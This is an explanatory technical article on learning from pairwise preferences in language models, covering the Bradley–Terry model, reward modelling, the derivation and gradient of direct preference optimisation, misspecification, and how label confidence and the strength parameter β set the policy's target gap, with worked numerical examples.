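# Loss functions for learning from pairwise preferences in language models, and the role of label confidence

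## What is a preference label, and what does its confidence mean?

Preference learning is a stage in training language models. People, or other models standing in for them, compare answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the preferred ones more probable. Developers use this method because almost anyone can choose between two answers, even though for most requests nobody can write down a formula for a good one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the method up to deep neural networks, using raters who compared one- to two-second clips of Atari games and simulated robots. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (OpenAI, 2022) applied it to a general-purpose assistant, InstructGPT. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, is a simpler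 descendant with many variants.

All of these methods learn from records that contain a prompt, two answers and a label showing which answer was preferred. The label is usually a single bit, but researchers also describe its "confidence", a term they use in at least three different ways.

### The policy and the reference model

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the prompt x and whatever it has already written. The probability of a whole answer y is the product of these, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out:

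π(y | x) = π(token 1 | x) × π(token 2 | x, token 1) × …

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 make an answer with probability 0.18. For a fixed prompt, a language model is a probability distribution over every answer it could give. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a distribution a *policy*, hence the symbol π. Whole answers have tiny probabilities (seventy tokens at one half each give about one in 10²¹), so researchers work with logarithms, which let them add instead of multiply. With natural logarithms, the usual choice in this field, that seventy-token answer has a log-probability of about −48.5.

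Before preference training begins, the developer saves a frozen copy of the starting model. This copy, called the reference model or πref, is the baseline for measuring how much training has changed the policy.

### Seven raters out of ten

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, reprint a question from a public dataset called MultiPref: is a gold or a silver necklace better for a gift? One answer takes 53 words and says that it depends on personal preference. Another takes 356 words and works through the factors. Call the short answer y1 and the long one y2, and suppose that ten raters read both and seven prefer y1. (The vote is invented. MultiPref has four raters to a pair.)

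A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers, y1 and y2, and a judgement of which is better. A hard label is a judgement written as "y1 is better", or simply 1. A soft label is a judgement written as a number such as 0.7, which is called the label confidence, p. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) treats a soft label as an estimate of the true preference probability and computes it by averaging the raters' votes, each of which is 0 or 1.

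### Sigmoid, log-odds, cross-entropy and KL divergence

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any number into a probability. For example, σ(0) is 0.5 and σ(3) is about 0.95. Its inverse is the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)). For the necklace pair, the log-odds are log(0.7/0.3), or 0.847. A confidence of 0.5 gives 0, a confidence of 0.99 gives 4.6, and the log-odds grow without limit as p approaches 1.

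Cross-entropy measures how badly a predicted probability q fits a label p:

−p log q − (1−p) log(1−q)

With a soft label of 0.7, a prediction of 0.7 has a loss of 0.611 and a prediction of 0.9 has a loss of 0.765. If the developer records the same judgement as 1, the order reverses, because the loss is then 0.357 for a prediction of 0.7 and 0.105 for a prediction of 0.9. The loss is lowest when the prediction equals the label, which for a hard label means certainty.

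Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

KL(π ‖ πref) = Σ π(y | x) log(π(y | x)/πref(y | x)), summed over all answers y

Suppose that only two answers are possible and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. A policy that gives them 0.7 and 0.3 has a KL of 0.082 from the reference, and one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a KL of 0.368. KL is zero only when the two distributions are identical, but it isn't quite a distance, because swapping the distributions changes 0.082 to 0.087. In the cross-entropy example above, the prediction of 0.9 had a cross-entropy of 0.765, which is the lowest possible value, 0.611, plus the KL from the label to that prediction, 0.154.

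### The Bradley–Terry model

Raters judge pairs, but a training method usually needs a score for each answer. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, connects the two. It gives every answer a hidden number, its reward r(x, y), and sets

P(y1 is preferred to y2 | x) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2))

Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players predicts who will win. For seven in ten raters to prefer the short answer, its reward must be 0.847 higher than the long answer's. Only the gap matters, so rewards of 0.847 and 0 give the same probability as rewards of 100.847 and 100.

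*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single scalar reward determines them, only the difference in reward matters, pairs are independent of each other, and the rater's identity has no effect. These are strong assumptions. If 70% of people prefer y2 to a third answer, y3, the two reward gaps add up to 1.69, and the model predicts that 84% will prefer y1 to y3 before anybody has compared them.

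The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent cyclic preferences. If y1 has a higher reward than y2, and y2 than y3, then y1 has a higher reward than y3, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out. Real groups can easily produce cycles, even when each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose three raters rank the answers, best first, as y1-y2-y3, y2-y3-y1 and y3-y1-y2. Two of the three prefer y1 to y2, two prefer y2 to y3, and two prefer y3 to y1. Rock-paper-scissors has the same structure, and *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) uses it as an example of an intransitive game. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, although 67% of the raters prefer the same answer in each pair. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces cycles to different attributes deciding different comparisons. For example, brevity might decide one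 pair and accuracy the next.

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) attribute the probability to the choice of rater. They define p as the probability that a person picked at random prefers y1, which is the share of people who do. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes how those people would have to judge answers for the Bradley-Terry model to hold. Each person adds a personal bias to the reward of each answer, and the biases are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with the same spread for every person and answer. The difference between two such draws follows a logistic distribution, which is why the model uses a sigmoid.

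The assumption that the spread is equal across prompts is doubtful, since some prompts are much vaguer than others. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) lets the spread vary by prompt and divides the reward gap by it. The inverse of the spread is rater consistency, κ, so the preference probability becomes σ(κ × reward gap). A gap of 0.847 with κ at 1 yields seven votes in ten, and so does a gap of 1.69 with κ at 0.5. Collecting more votes on that pair therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

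### Three meanings of "confidence"

Label confidence, in the sense of p, is the share of people who prefer y1. A developer may also use the term to mean the probability that a label was recorded without error. A rater who says "I'm confident that y1 wins" often means that y1 is *much* better.

The flip rate, ε, is the probability that an error makes the recorded label the reverse of the true one. Christiano and colleagues built a version of this into their reward model in 2017. They assumed that the rater answers at random 10% of the time, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate, however obvious the comparison. Half of the random answers are right, so the assumption amounts to a flip rate of 5%, and no pair can have a predicted probability above 95%. On the necklace pair, a 5% flip rate would turn a true share of 0.70 into an expected recorded share of 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 ×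 0.30, or 0.68. Errors pull the recorded share towards one half, but real disagreement between people can also produce a share near one half.

In some datasets, raters state directly how much better one response is than the other. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* dataset, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters say whether the preferred response was slightly better, better or much better, and scored these 1, 2 and 3.

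A pair of answers can be high on one of the three and low on another. If two answers are identical except for a typo in one, everybody prefers the clean copy, though it is barely better. In HelpSteer2-Preference, when two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. "Consistent" is weaker than unanimous here, because outlying votes had been removed. Zhang and colleagues found that in 11% of MultiPref pairs, and 15% of pairs in the older HelpSteer2 dataset, some raters strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other. In such pairs, the share of raters who prefer a given answer may be near one half even though hardly anyone thinks the answers are close.

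Recording errors are a separate problem. All ten raters may prefer y1, but a bug that swaps two columns will save the label as y2. The necklace example contains no such error. The three dissenters like detail, and a label that records one of their votes correctly records a minority view. Zhang and colleagues think most disagreement is of this kind. Counting only pairs where someone held more than a slight preference, they found that raters disagreed in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause. Length, formatting and vague prompts were common causes, while errors in the answers appeared in 14% and 24% of the two samples. The sorting required judgement, and the three authors who did it agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa was just under 0.6), but their general conclusion is plausible.

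Other researchers would treat much of the same disagreement as noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, an early public collection of human comparisons, are noisy, though it acknowledges that noise is ambiguous when the judgements are subjective. The estimate counts samples flagged by a detection method, which are not necessarily mistakes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that a rater may have had no preference until the form required one, a possibility that none of the three meanings covers well.

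Strength and share are related. Khorasani and colleagues checked this on HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA's successor dataset, by hiding one rater's vote wherever the remaining raters agreed on a winner. The hidden vote matched theirs 96.35% of the time when their average strength was 1.5 or less, and 100% of the time above that. The 100% should be discounted because of how the dataset was filtered. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain that they kept the three closest votes on each pair and discarded the pair if those votes spanned more than two points. Two votes of "better" for y1 and one of "slightly better" for y2 span three points, so a pair like that would have been removed before the test. Khorasani and colleagues rightly don't claim that strength labels work as calibrated probabilities.

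### How a judgement becomes a hard label

Suppose the developer wants a single bit for the necklace pair. There are three common ways to get one, and they needn't agree.

The cheapest way to label a pair is to ask one rater. Azar and colleagues describe each label collected this way as the toss of a biased coin. If 70% of raters prefer y1, the label is "y1" with probability 0.7 and "y2" with probability 0.3. InstructGPT's data were close to this. A labeler ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into all its pairs, up to 36. The labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If raters split in the same proportion on every pair, that rate would mean about 84% of them favoured the same answer. Pairs differ, so this is only a rough guide, but a seven-to-three split is not unusual.

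A majority vote uses the votes of all ten of these raters and returns "y1", the same label it would return if the vote were unanimous. According to Zhang and colleagues, majority voting is standard practice when several people have labelled the same pair.

The remaining way to get a hard label is to compute a score and cut it at a threshold. The score may be a probability from an AI judge, with everything above 0.5 becoming 1, or an average of strength ratings. Suppose the seven raters who prefer the short necklace answer (y1) find it slightly better (+1 each), while the three who prefer the long one (y2) find it much better (−3 each). The average is −0.2, so a threshold at zero gives a hard label for y2, against the majority. The HelpSteer datasets instead round the average to the nearest whole number, which here gives 0, a tie, and ties are left out of reward-model training. The same ten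 opinions can therefore produce a label for y1, a label for y2 or no label, depending on the method. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 22% of the samples ended up as ties. Even votes of −1, −1 and +1 produce a tie, because their average of about −0.33 rounds to 0, although two of the three raters agree.

Soft labels have long been an option alongside hard ones. When a rater judged two clips equally good, Christiano and colleagues recorded a soft label of 0.5, splitting the preference equally between the clips.

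### The two-stage route

The older way of learning from such labels has two stages, and DPO makes most sense as a shortcut through them.

In the first stage, the developer trains a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)), which is the cross-entropy from earlier with the label set to 1 and the Bradley–Terry probability as the prediction. The difference between the outputs for two answers then estimates the log-odds that a person would prefer the first to the second. OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for InstructGPT, even when the policy had 175 billion, partly because training was unstable with a larger reward model.

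In the second stage the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Left alone, this would drive the policy towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. The developer therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference model and maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ πref)

The strength parameter β sets how heavily the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model. (Some papers write it τ or call it a temperature, but it is unrelated to the temperature used when sampling text.) In the earlier example, there are two possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and the reward gap is 0.847. Shifting the policy to 0.7 and 0.3 raises the average reward by 0.169 and the KL by 0.082. Shifting it to 0.9 and 0.1 raises them by 0.339 and 0.368. The net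 gain is the increase in reward minus β times the increase in KL. With β at 1, the smaller shift has the higher net gain, at +0.087 against −0.029. With β at 0.1, the penalty is so small that the larger shift does better, at 0.302 against 0.161.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) still calls this the standard approach, but it is cumbersome because it requires a second network and a reinforcement learning loop that must be kept stable. DPO removes both by writing the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, so the preference pairs can train the policy directly.

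## How is the direct preference optimisation loss derived?

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with the objective from the second stage of the older method. They derive the policy that maximises it, rearrange that formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, and then train the policy as though it were the reward model. Every step is exact as long as the policy can be any probability distribution, but a real language model can't represent every distribution.

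### The best policy for a given reward

Fix a prompt x and a reward function r. The quantity to maximise is

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ πref)

where the average runs over the answers y that the policy writes. KL is itself an average over the same answers, of log(π(y | x)/πref(y | x)), so both terms fit under one average:

average of [ r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/πref(y | x)) ]

Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

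average of [ log(π(y | x)/πref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β ]

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the bracket collapses into a single logarithm:

average of log( π(y | x) / (πref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)) )

This looks like the KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator. It isn't quite one, because the denominators don't add up to 1 across all the answers. Dividing them by their sum fixes that. The sum is called the partition function,

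Z(x) = Σ πref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β), summed over all answers y

and the rescaled distribution is

π*(y | x) = πref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

With π* in place, the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z doesn't depend on π, so only the KL term matters, and KL can't go below zero. To see why, note that log t is never more than t − 1 and equals it only at t = 1. Therefore

−KL(π ‖ π*) = Σ π log(π*/π) ≤ Σ π (π*/π − 1) = 1 − 1 = 0

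with equality only when π and π* are identical (Gibbs' inequality). The best policy is π*. This formula was not new in 2023, and Rafailov and colleagues credit it to earlier papers going back to 2007.

The best policy, π*, gives each answer a probability proportional to the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β). For the two necklace answers, with rewards of 0.847 and 0, a reference probability of 0.5 each and β at 1, the products are 0.5 × 2.333 = 1.167 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Dividing each by their sum, 1.667, gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. These probabilities, which beat 0.9 and 0.1 earlier, are therefore the best possible at that β. A smaller β would move the optimum further from the reference.

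### From the reward to the loss

For a real model, Z is hopeless to compute directly, because it is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10³²⁹ answers that are seventy tokens long. DPO gets around this by never needing Z. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/πref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

In the necklace example, log(0.7/0.5) is 0.336, log(0.3/0.5) is −0.511 and log Z is 0.511. Adding log Z to each log ratio gives 0.847 and 0, which are the correct rewards.

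The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and subtracting one from the other removes it:

r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) = β [ log(π*(y1 | x)/πref(y1 | x)) − log(π*(y2 | x)/πref(y2 | x)) ] = βΔ

The bracket is the log-ratio gap, Δ. It measures how much the policy has raised the log-probability of y1 relative to y2, compared with the reference model. The probability that a rater prefers y1 is then σ(βΔ). (The cancellation depends on the shared prompt. Answers to two different prompts would leave two different values of Z behind.)

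So far Δ belongs to the ideal policy π*, which nobody has. The last step is to put the policy in training in its place and fit it to the labels, exactly as one would fit a reward model. If y1 is the preferred answer, the loss for the pair is

−log σ(βΔ)

and DPO minimises its average over the dataset. This is the reward-model loss from the first stage of the older route, with the margin βΔ standing where the reward gap used to be.

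Lambert's *Lecture 6*, from a course on post-training, implements the core of the loss in four lines of code: take the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the policy, do the same under the reference model, subtract the second difference from the first, and apply the log-sigmoid. The policy generates no text during training. The reference model never changes, so a developer can compute its log-probabilities once and store them, which Lambert says cuts peak memory by about half.

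Rafailov and colleagues call β log(π/πref) the implicit reward. They prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function is equivalent to one of this form. Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, because such a difference changes neither the preferences they predict nor the best policy for them. For a reward r(x, y), the equivalent reward of this form is r(x, y) − β log Z(x). The β log Z(x) term also cancels for a full ranking of several answers under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings.

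### The gradient and its weight

Write u for the margin βΔ. The derivative of −log σ(u) is −σ′(u)/σ(u). Since σ′(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), this simplifies to −(1 − σ(u)), or −σ(−u). The chain rule then multiplies it by the gradient of u with respect to the model's parameters. The reference model is frozen, so its terms drop out and leave β[∇log π(y1 | x) − ∇log π(y2 | x)]. Together:

∇loss = −β × σ(−βΔ) × [ ∇log π(y1 | x) − ∇log π(y2 | x) ]

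Each training step moves against the gradient, raising the preferred answer's log-probability and lowering the other answer's. The update is scaled by the weight σ(−βΔ), which is the probability that the current policy, read as a reward model, assigns to the other answer being preferred. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so Δ is 0 and the weight is 0.5 for every pair. If the policy later ranks a pair badly wrong, with βΔ = −3, the weight is 0.95. At βΔ = +3 the weight is 0.05, and the pair contributes little to the update.

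Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weight can make the language model degenerate. The gradient in the paper's main text is correct, but the derivation in Appendix A.4 has the two answers swapped, which makes the weight largest for pairs the model already ranks correctly.

### One update in numbers

Suppose that the raters preferred the short necklace answer, y1, and that partway through training the log-probabilities are as follows. (These numbers are invented.)

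| | Reference model | Policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1, short, preferred | −50 | −49 | +1 |
| y2, long | −300 | −296 | +4 |

The log-ratio gap is 1 − 4 = −3. With β = 0.1, the margin is −0.3, so the policy predicts that y1 wins with probability σ(−0.3) = 0.426. The loss is −log 0.426 = 0.854. The weight is σ(0.3) = 0.574, so the factor in front of the bracket is 0.1 × 0.574 = 0.0574.

The policy ranks this pair wrongly, even though it gives y1 a far higher probability than the much longer y2. Subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities removes the effect of length and shows that training has so far favoured y2, the wrong answer.

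To see the size of a step, suppose the two log-probabilities were the adjustable parameters. With a learning rate of 10, the log-probability of y1 would rise by 0.574 to −48.43, and that of y2 would fall by the same amount to −296.57. The gap would shrink from −3 to −1.85, and the loss would fall from 0.854 to 0.790.

In a real network, both answers' log-probabilities depend on the same parameters, so a step that lowers one can also lower the other. The loss doesn't prevent this, because it depends only on the gap between them. If the log-probability of y1 falls by 2 while that of y2 falls by 10, the gap still grows by 8 and the loss decreases. Lambert illustrates the problem with a DPO run on a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model, where the preferred answers' log-probabilities can fall as the margin widens.

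### When DPO matches the two-stage route

Rafailov and colleagues assumed that the Bradley–Terry model is true and derived that DPO reaches the same policy as training a reward model and then maximising its reward under the KL penalty. If the result depends on that assumption, it may not hold in practice, because real preferences contain cycles and other violations of the model.

Azar and colleagues show that the assumption is unnecessary. Their Proposition 4 requires only that the reward-model loss has a minimiser with finite rewards, which fails, for example, if one answer wins every comparison. By the algebra above, the reward-model loss at any reward function r equals the DPO loss at its best policy π*. Every policy is also the best policy for some reward function, namely its own implicit reward. So if r minimises the reward-model loss, π* must minimise the DPO loss, because the implicit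 reward of any policy with a lower DPO loss would have a lower reward-model loss than r. The same reasoning shows that if a policy minimises the DPO loss, its implicit reward minimises the reward-model loss.

The derivation does not guarantee that the answer shared by DPO and the two-stage route is a good one. For the three raters whose rankings form a cycle, the best-fitting rewards are all equal if the dataset compares the three pairs equally often. The two-stage route then has no reward differences to optimise, so it stays at the reference model. DPO does the same, and neither method captures the cycle.

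The equivalence also holds only at exact minima. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* stresses that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution. RLHF subtracts the KL penalty at every training step, so a DPO run that stops early has no comparable protection.

The DPO loss also doesn't determine how probable the policy should make answers that are missing from the dataset. Azar and colleagues give an example for their own loss that carries over to DPO. Suppose there are three possible answers, but the data compare only y1 with y2. With a uniform reference model, β at 1 and 70% of raters preferring y1, the loss is lowest whenever the policy makes y1 seven-thirds as probable as y2. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0 satisfy this, but so do 0.07, 0.03 and 0.9. 90% of the time, the second policy gives an answer that no rater has seen, and the DPO loss doesn't penalise this. A reward model's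 estimate for y3 would also be extrapolated, but during reinforcement learning the policy generates its own answers and incurs the KL penalty if it generates y3 too often. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a theorem by Song and colleagues that, to reach the best policy, DPO needs data covering the answers of every policy under consideration, while online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of the best policy's answers.

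### When the policy cannot represent the reward

Azar and colleagues' proof relies on the model being able to represent every policy. No real language model can, because it has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and answer. Its parameters can produce only some sets of implicit rewards, and the true reward usually isn't among them. Statisticians call such a model misspecified, and *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) examines the consequences.

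DPO then finds the closest available fit. Gopalan and colleagues prove that it minimises a weighted sum, over all pairs, of the KL divergence from the true preference probability to the one the policy implies. Each pair's weight is the number of times it is compared in the dataset. If the policy can express the true reward, the weights don't matter, because the divergence can be zero for every pair. Otherwise, the result depends on which pairs the developer collected most often.

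In a small example, one prompt has three answers, y1, y2 and y3, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, so y2 is the best. The reference model gives each answer a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so raising the probability of y1 lowers that of y2, and vice versa. Apart from a shared constant, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0.

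Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between y1 and y3. Raters prefer y1 in σ(1), or 73%, of them, and DPO fits that share by setting βθ to 1. With β at 10, θ is 0.1 and the probabilities become 0.367, 0.301 and 0.332. The best answer, y2, is now the least probable of the three, and the average reward has fallen from 1 to 0.968. This happens even though the labels were sampled from the true preferences, the data was unlimited, and the optimiser found the exact minimum.

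If nearly all the comparisons are between y1 and y2 instead, DPO sets θ to −0.05 and the average reward rises to 1.017. Given accurate rewards, the two-stage route also sets θ to about −0.05, however often each pair appears in the data. Both methods adjust only one parameter, but the two-stage route maximises the penalised reward, while DPO fits the comparisons as closely as possible. Even a moderate imbalance can make DPO move θ in the wrong direction. If the other two pairs are equally common, this happens once the y1–y3 comparisons outnumber each of them by more than about 3.65 to 1.

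The proposed correction, AuxDPO, relies on a limited policy having the same optimum for many different rewards. In the example, adding the same amount to the rewards of y1 and y2 doesn't change the best θ near the starting point, because θ only trades one off against the other and both start with equal probability. AuxDPO therefore adds an adjustable number, δ, to each answer's implicit reward, but permits only changes that leave the best θ the same. With βθ at −0.5 and δ at 1.5, 1.5 and 0 for the three answers, the total rewards are 1, 2 and 0, which are the true ones. All three pairs now fit perfectly, so it no longer matters how often each was compared, and θ is −0.05.

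For a real model, AuxDPO trains one such number for each answer in the dataset, alongside the policy. A penalty calculated from the gradients of the reference model's log-probabilities keeps these numbers close to the harmless directions. Gopalan and colleagues prove that this method recovers the two-stage optimum, up to a small error, when β is large enough.

They tested it on three models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. In all twelve comparisons, AuxDPO gave the preferred answer a higher likelihood than the rejected one more often than DPO did, though IPO, Azar and colleagues' alternative loss, beat both in one comparison. Writing good answers is a stronger test than ranking two given ones, so the results for the answers Llama 3.1 8B generated to the exam questions in MMLU-Pro are more informative. Its accuracy was 25.4% before any preference training. Training on UltraFeedback,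 a general preference dataset, raised it to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Training on MMLU-Pro questions themselves raised it to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

These gains are large, and they fit the theory in one respect, because AuxDPO had a clear advantage when only a small part of the network was trainable, which is where misspecification should do the most harm. But the experiments include no two-stage run, so they can't show that AuxDPO reaches its target policy. The theory also covers only large values of β, which keep the policy close to the reference, whereas Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5. The three-answer example proves that DPO can make a policy worse on clean data, but how often this happens in models with billions of parameters is unknown.

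### The experiments of 2023

The original tests of direct preference optimisation used models of up to 6 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They compared it mainly with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for the second stage.

Rafailov and colleagues first had GPT-2-large continue film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Because the reward was known, they could plot it against the KL divergence from the reference model over 22 training runs. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of KL, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier. The two methods have the same objective, so this was evidence that PPO was optimising it poorly.

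They then trained a 6-billion-parameter model, GPT-J, to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the results with summaries written by people and preferred DPO's in about 61% of cases and PPO's in 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, which was the best setting for PPO. When human judges compared the two methods' summaries with each other, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's did so 26% of the time. In a third task, single-turn dialogue, DPO did about as well as drawing 128 answers and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. The dialogue task had no working PPO baseline, because the researchers couldn't find a prompt or temperature at which a publicly available PPO model beat the untuned base model.

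The paper showed that DPO could compete with PPO as researchers ran it in 2023, on small models, with GPT-4 doing much of the judging. It could not show that DPO would keep up with well-tuned reinforcement learning on larger models, which it listed as future work.

### DPO in 2025 and 2026

According to Lambert, it took people a few months, until about autumn 2023, to find data and settings that made DPO work well, and models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then prompted a lot of research. He also says that most DPO training now uses labels from a strong AI model instead of human raters.

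DPO is still in use, usually as one stage among several. Lambert lists four model families from the second half of 2025 that used it. SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 were trained with DPO on reasoning traces, after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Liquid AI trained LFM2 with a length-normalised version before a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. For Nemotron 3, NVIDIA combined DPO with a second loss, Binary Classifier Optimization, on data that a reward model had scored. DPO was meant to remove the separate reward model, but NVIDIA used one to prepare the data.

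All four are open-weight models, so they are weak evidence of what the companies with the strongest closed models do. Lambert hypothesises that DPO has a low profile at the frontier because most large laboratories have the engineers to run methods with higher peak performance. He thinks DPO can produce a good model but not the best one, because training on a fixed dataset slightly limits how well it can perform. It seems to suit recipes that draw their training data from many teacher models, as Olmo's does, and he suspects that it contributes less when the rest of the training is cleaner.

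## How does the strength parameter β relate to label confidence?

The loss −log σ(βΔ) assumes a hard label. If the label is a probability p, the developer can put the policy's prediction, σ(βΔ), into the full cross-entropy instead:

−p log σ(βΔ) − (1−p) log σ(−βΔ)

The derivative with respect to Δ is β(σ(βΔ) − p). It is negative while the prediction is below p and positive once the prediction is above p, so the loss has a single lowest point, where σ(βΔ) = p. Taking the log-odds of both sides and dividing by β gives the log-ratio gap at that point:

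Δ* = log(p/(1−p))/β

The label's confidence and β together determine how far the policy should move. Ten hard labels on the same pair, seven for y1 and three for y2, give the same Δ* as one soft label of 0.7, because the average of the ten losses is the expression above with p = 0.7.

| Label confidence p | Log-odds | Δ* at β = 0.1 | Δ* at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.405 | 4.05 | 0.81 |
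| 0.7 | 0.847 | 8.47 | 1.69 |
| 0.9 | 2.197 | 21.97 | 4.39 |
| 0.99 | 4.595 | 45.95 | 9.19 |
| 1 | infinite | no finite value | no finite value |

Raising the label confidence p from 0.7 to 0.9 makes the target gap 2.6 times as large. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.039 while keeping p fixed has the same effect. Errors in p change the target gap most when p is near 0 or 1. At β = 0.1, recording 0.99 instead of 0.98 raises the gap by 7, while recording 0.51 instead of 0.50 raises it by 0.4.

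A gap of 8.47 means that the policy has made y1 about 4,800 times more probable relative to y2 than it was under the reference model. In a long answer, this requires only a small change per token. If the whole gap came from making a 400-token y2 less probable, the probability of each token would only have to drop by about 2%.

The formula holds only if the policy can fit each pair independently of the others. It would give every pair a gap of 6.9 at β = 0.1 for the three raters whose rankings form a cycle, but the three gaps around the cycle must add up to zero. This kind of conflict can't arise when a prompt has only one pair, which Khorasani and colleagues note is often the case in preference datasets. Different prompts still share the network's parameters, so a real training run only approximates Δ*.

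### Why labels identify only a ratio

Raters with consistency κ choose y1 with probability σ(κ(r1 − r2)), so

Δ* = κ(r1 − r2)/β

With a reward gap of 0.847, κ at 1 and β at 0.1, raters choose y1 70% of the time and the target is 8.47. If the raters were twice as consistent (κ = 2), they would choose y1 84% of the time and the target would double to 16.9. Halving β to 0.05 with the original raters also doubles the target. The developer knows β but usually doesn't know κ, because it can't be separated from the reward gap using the votes alone.

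Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, derives the same ratio by starting from λ, the weight the developer wants the KL penalty to have against the true reward. For the best policy, the true reward gap is λΔ, so raters choose y1 with probability σ(κλΔ). The DPO prediction, σ(βΔ), matches this if β = κλ. (Kruzhilov writes it as λ divided by the raters' noise, which is 1/κ.) A developer who fixes β at 0.1 therefore gets an effective penalty weight of 0.1/κ. If a more careful annotation team doubles κ, the effective penalty halves, even though the quality of the answers hasn't changed.

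Using one value of β for the whole dataset also treats consistent votes on a pair as if they showed a large difference in quality. For two answers that differ only by a typo, p might be 0.99, which makes the target 46 at β = 0.1. Two answers that differ hugely in quality would get the same target if the vote were the same.

### What the policy then samples

The gap is the change in log-odds from the reference model to the policy. Exponentiating Δ* turns it into a statement about how often the policy gives each answer:

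π(y1 | x)/π(y2 | x) = πref(y1 | x)/πref(y2 | x) × (p/(1−p))^(1/β)

If the reference model gives the two necklace answers equal odds and p is 0.7, the policy's odds in favor of the short answer are (7/3)^(1/β). When β is 1, the split is 70/30, the same as the vote. When β is 0.5, the short answer gets 84%. When β is 0.1, a common setting, it gets 99.98%, so the answer that three in ten raters preferred appears about once in 4,800 responses.

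The label was correct in all three cases, so correct soft labels do not by themselves preserve minority answers. To get a 70/30 split at β = 0.1, the developer would have to record the vote as 0.52.

Neither the reward nor the KL penalty favours matching the vote, so the mismatch isn't an optimisation failure. Often the developer wouldn't want to match it. If users have the same tastes as the raters, a model that always gives the short answer gives users the answer they prefer 70% of the time, compared with 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) for a model that splits its answers 70/30. Matching the vote makes sense when variety is itself useful, for example when people use the model to learn what a population thinks.

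### Preference collapse

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the near-disappearance of minority answers "preference collapse". They study the two-stage route and assume a reward model that represents the raters perfectly, so bad labels or overfitting can't cause the collapse in their analysis. They calculate in an appendix that with β at 0.1, any answer preferred by more than 70% of raters gets a probability above 99%, which agrees with the earlier figure of 99.98%.

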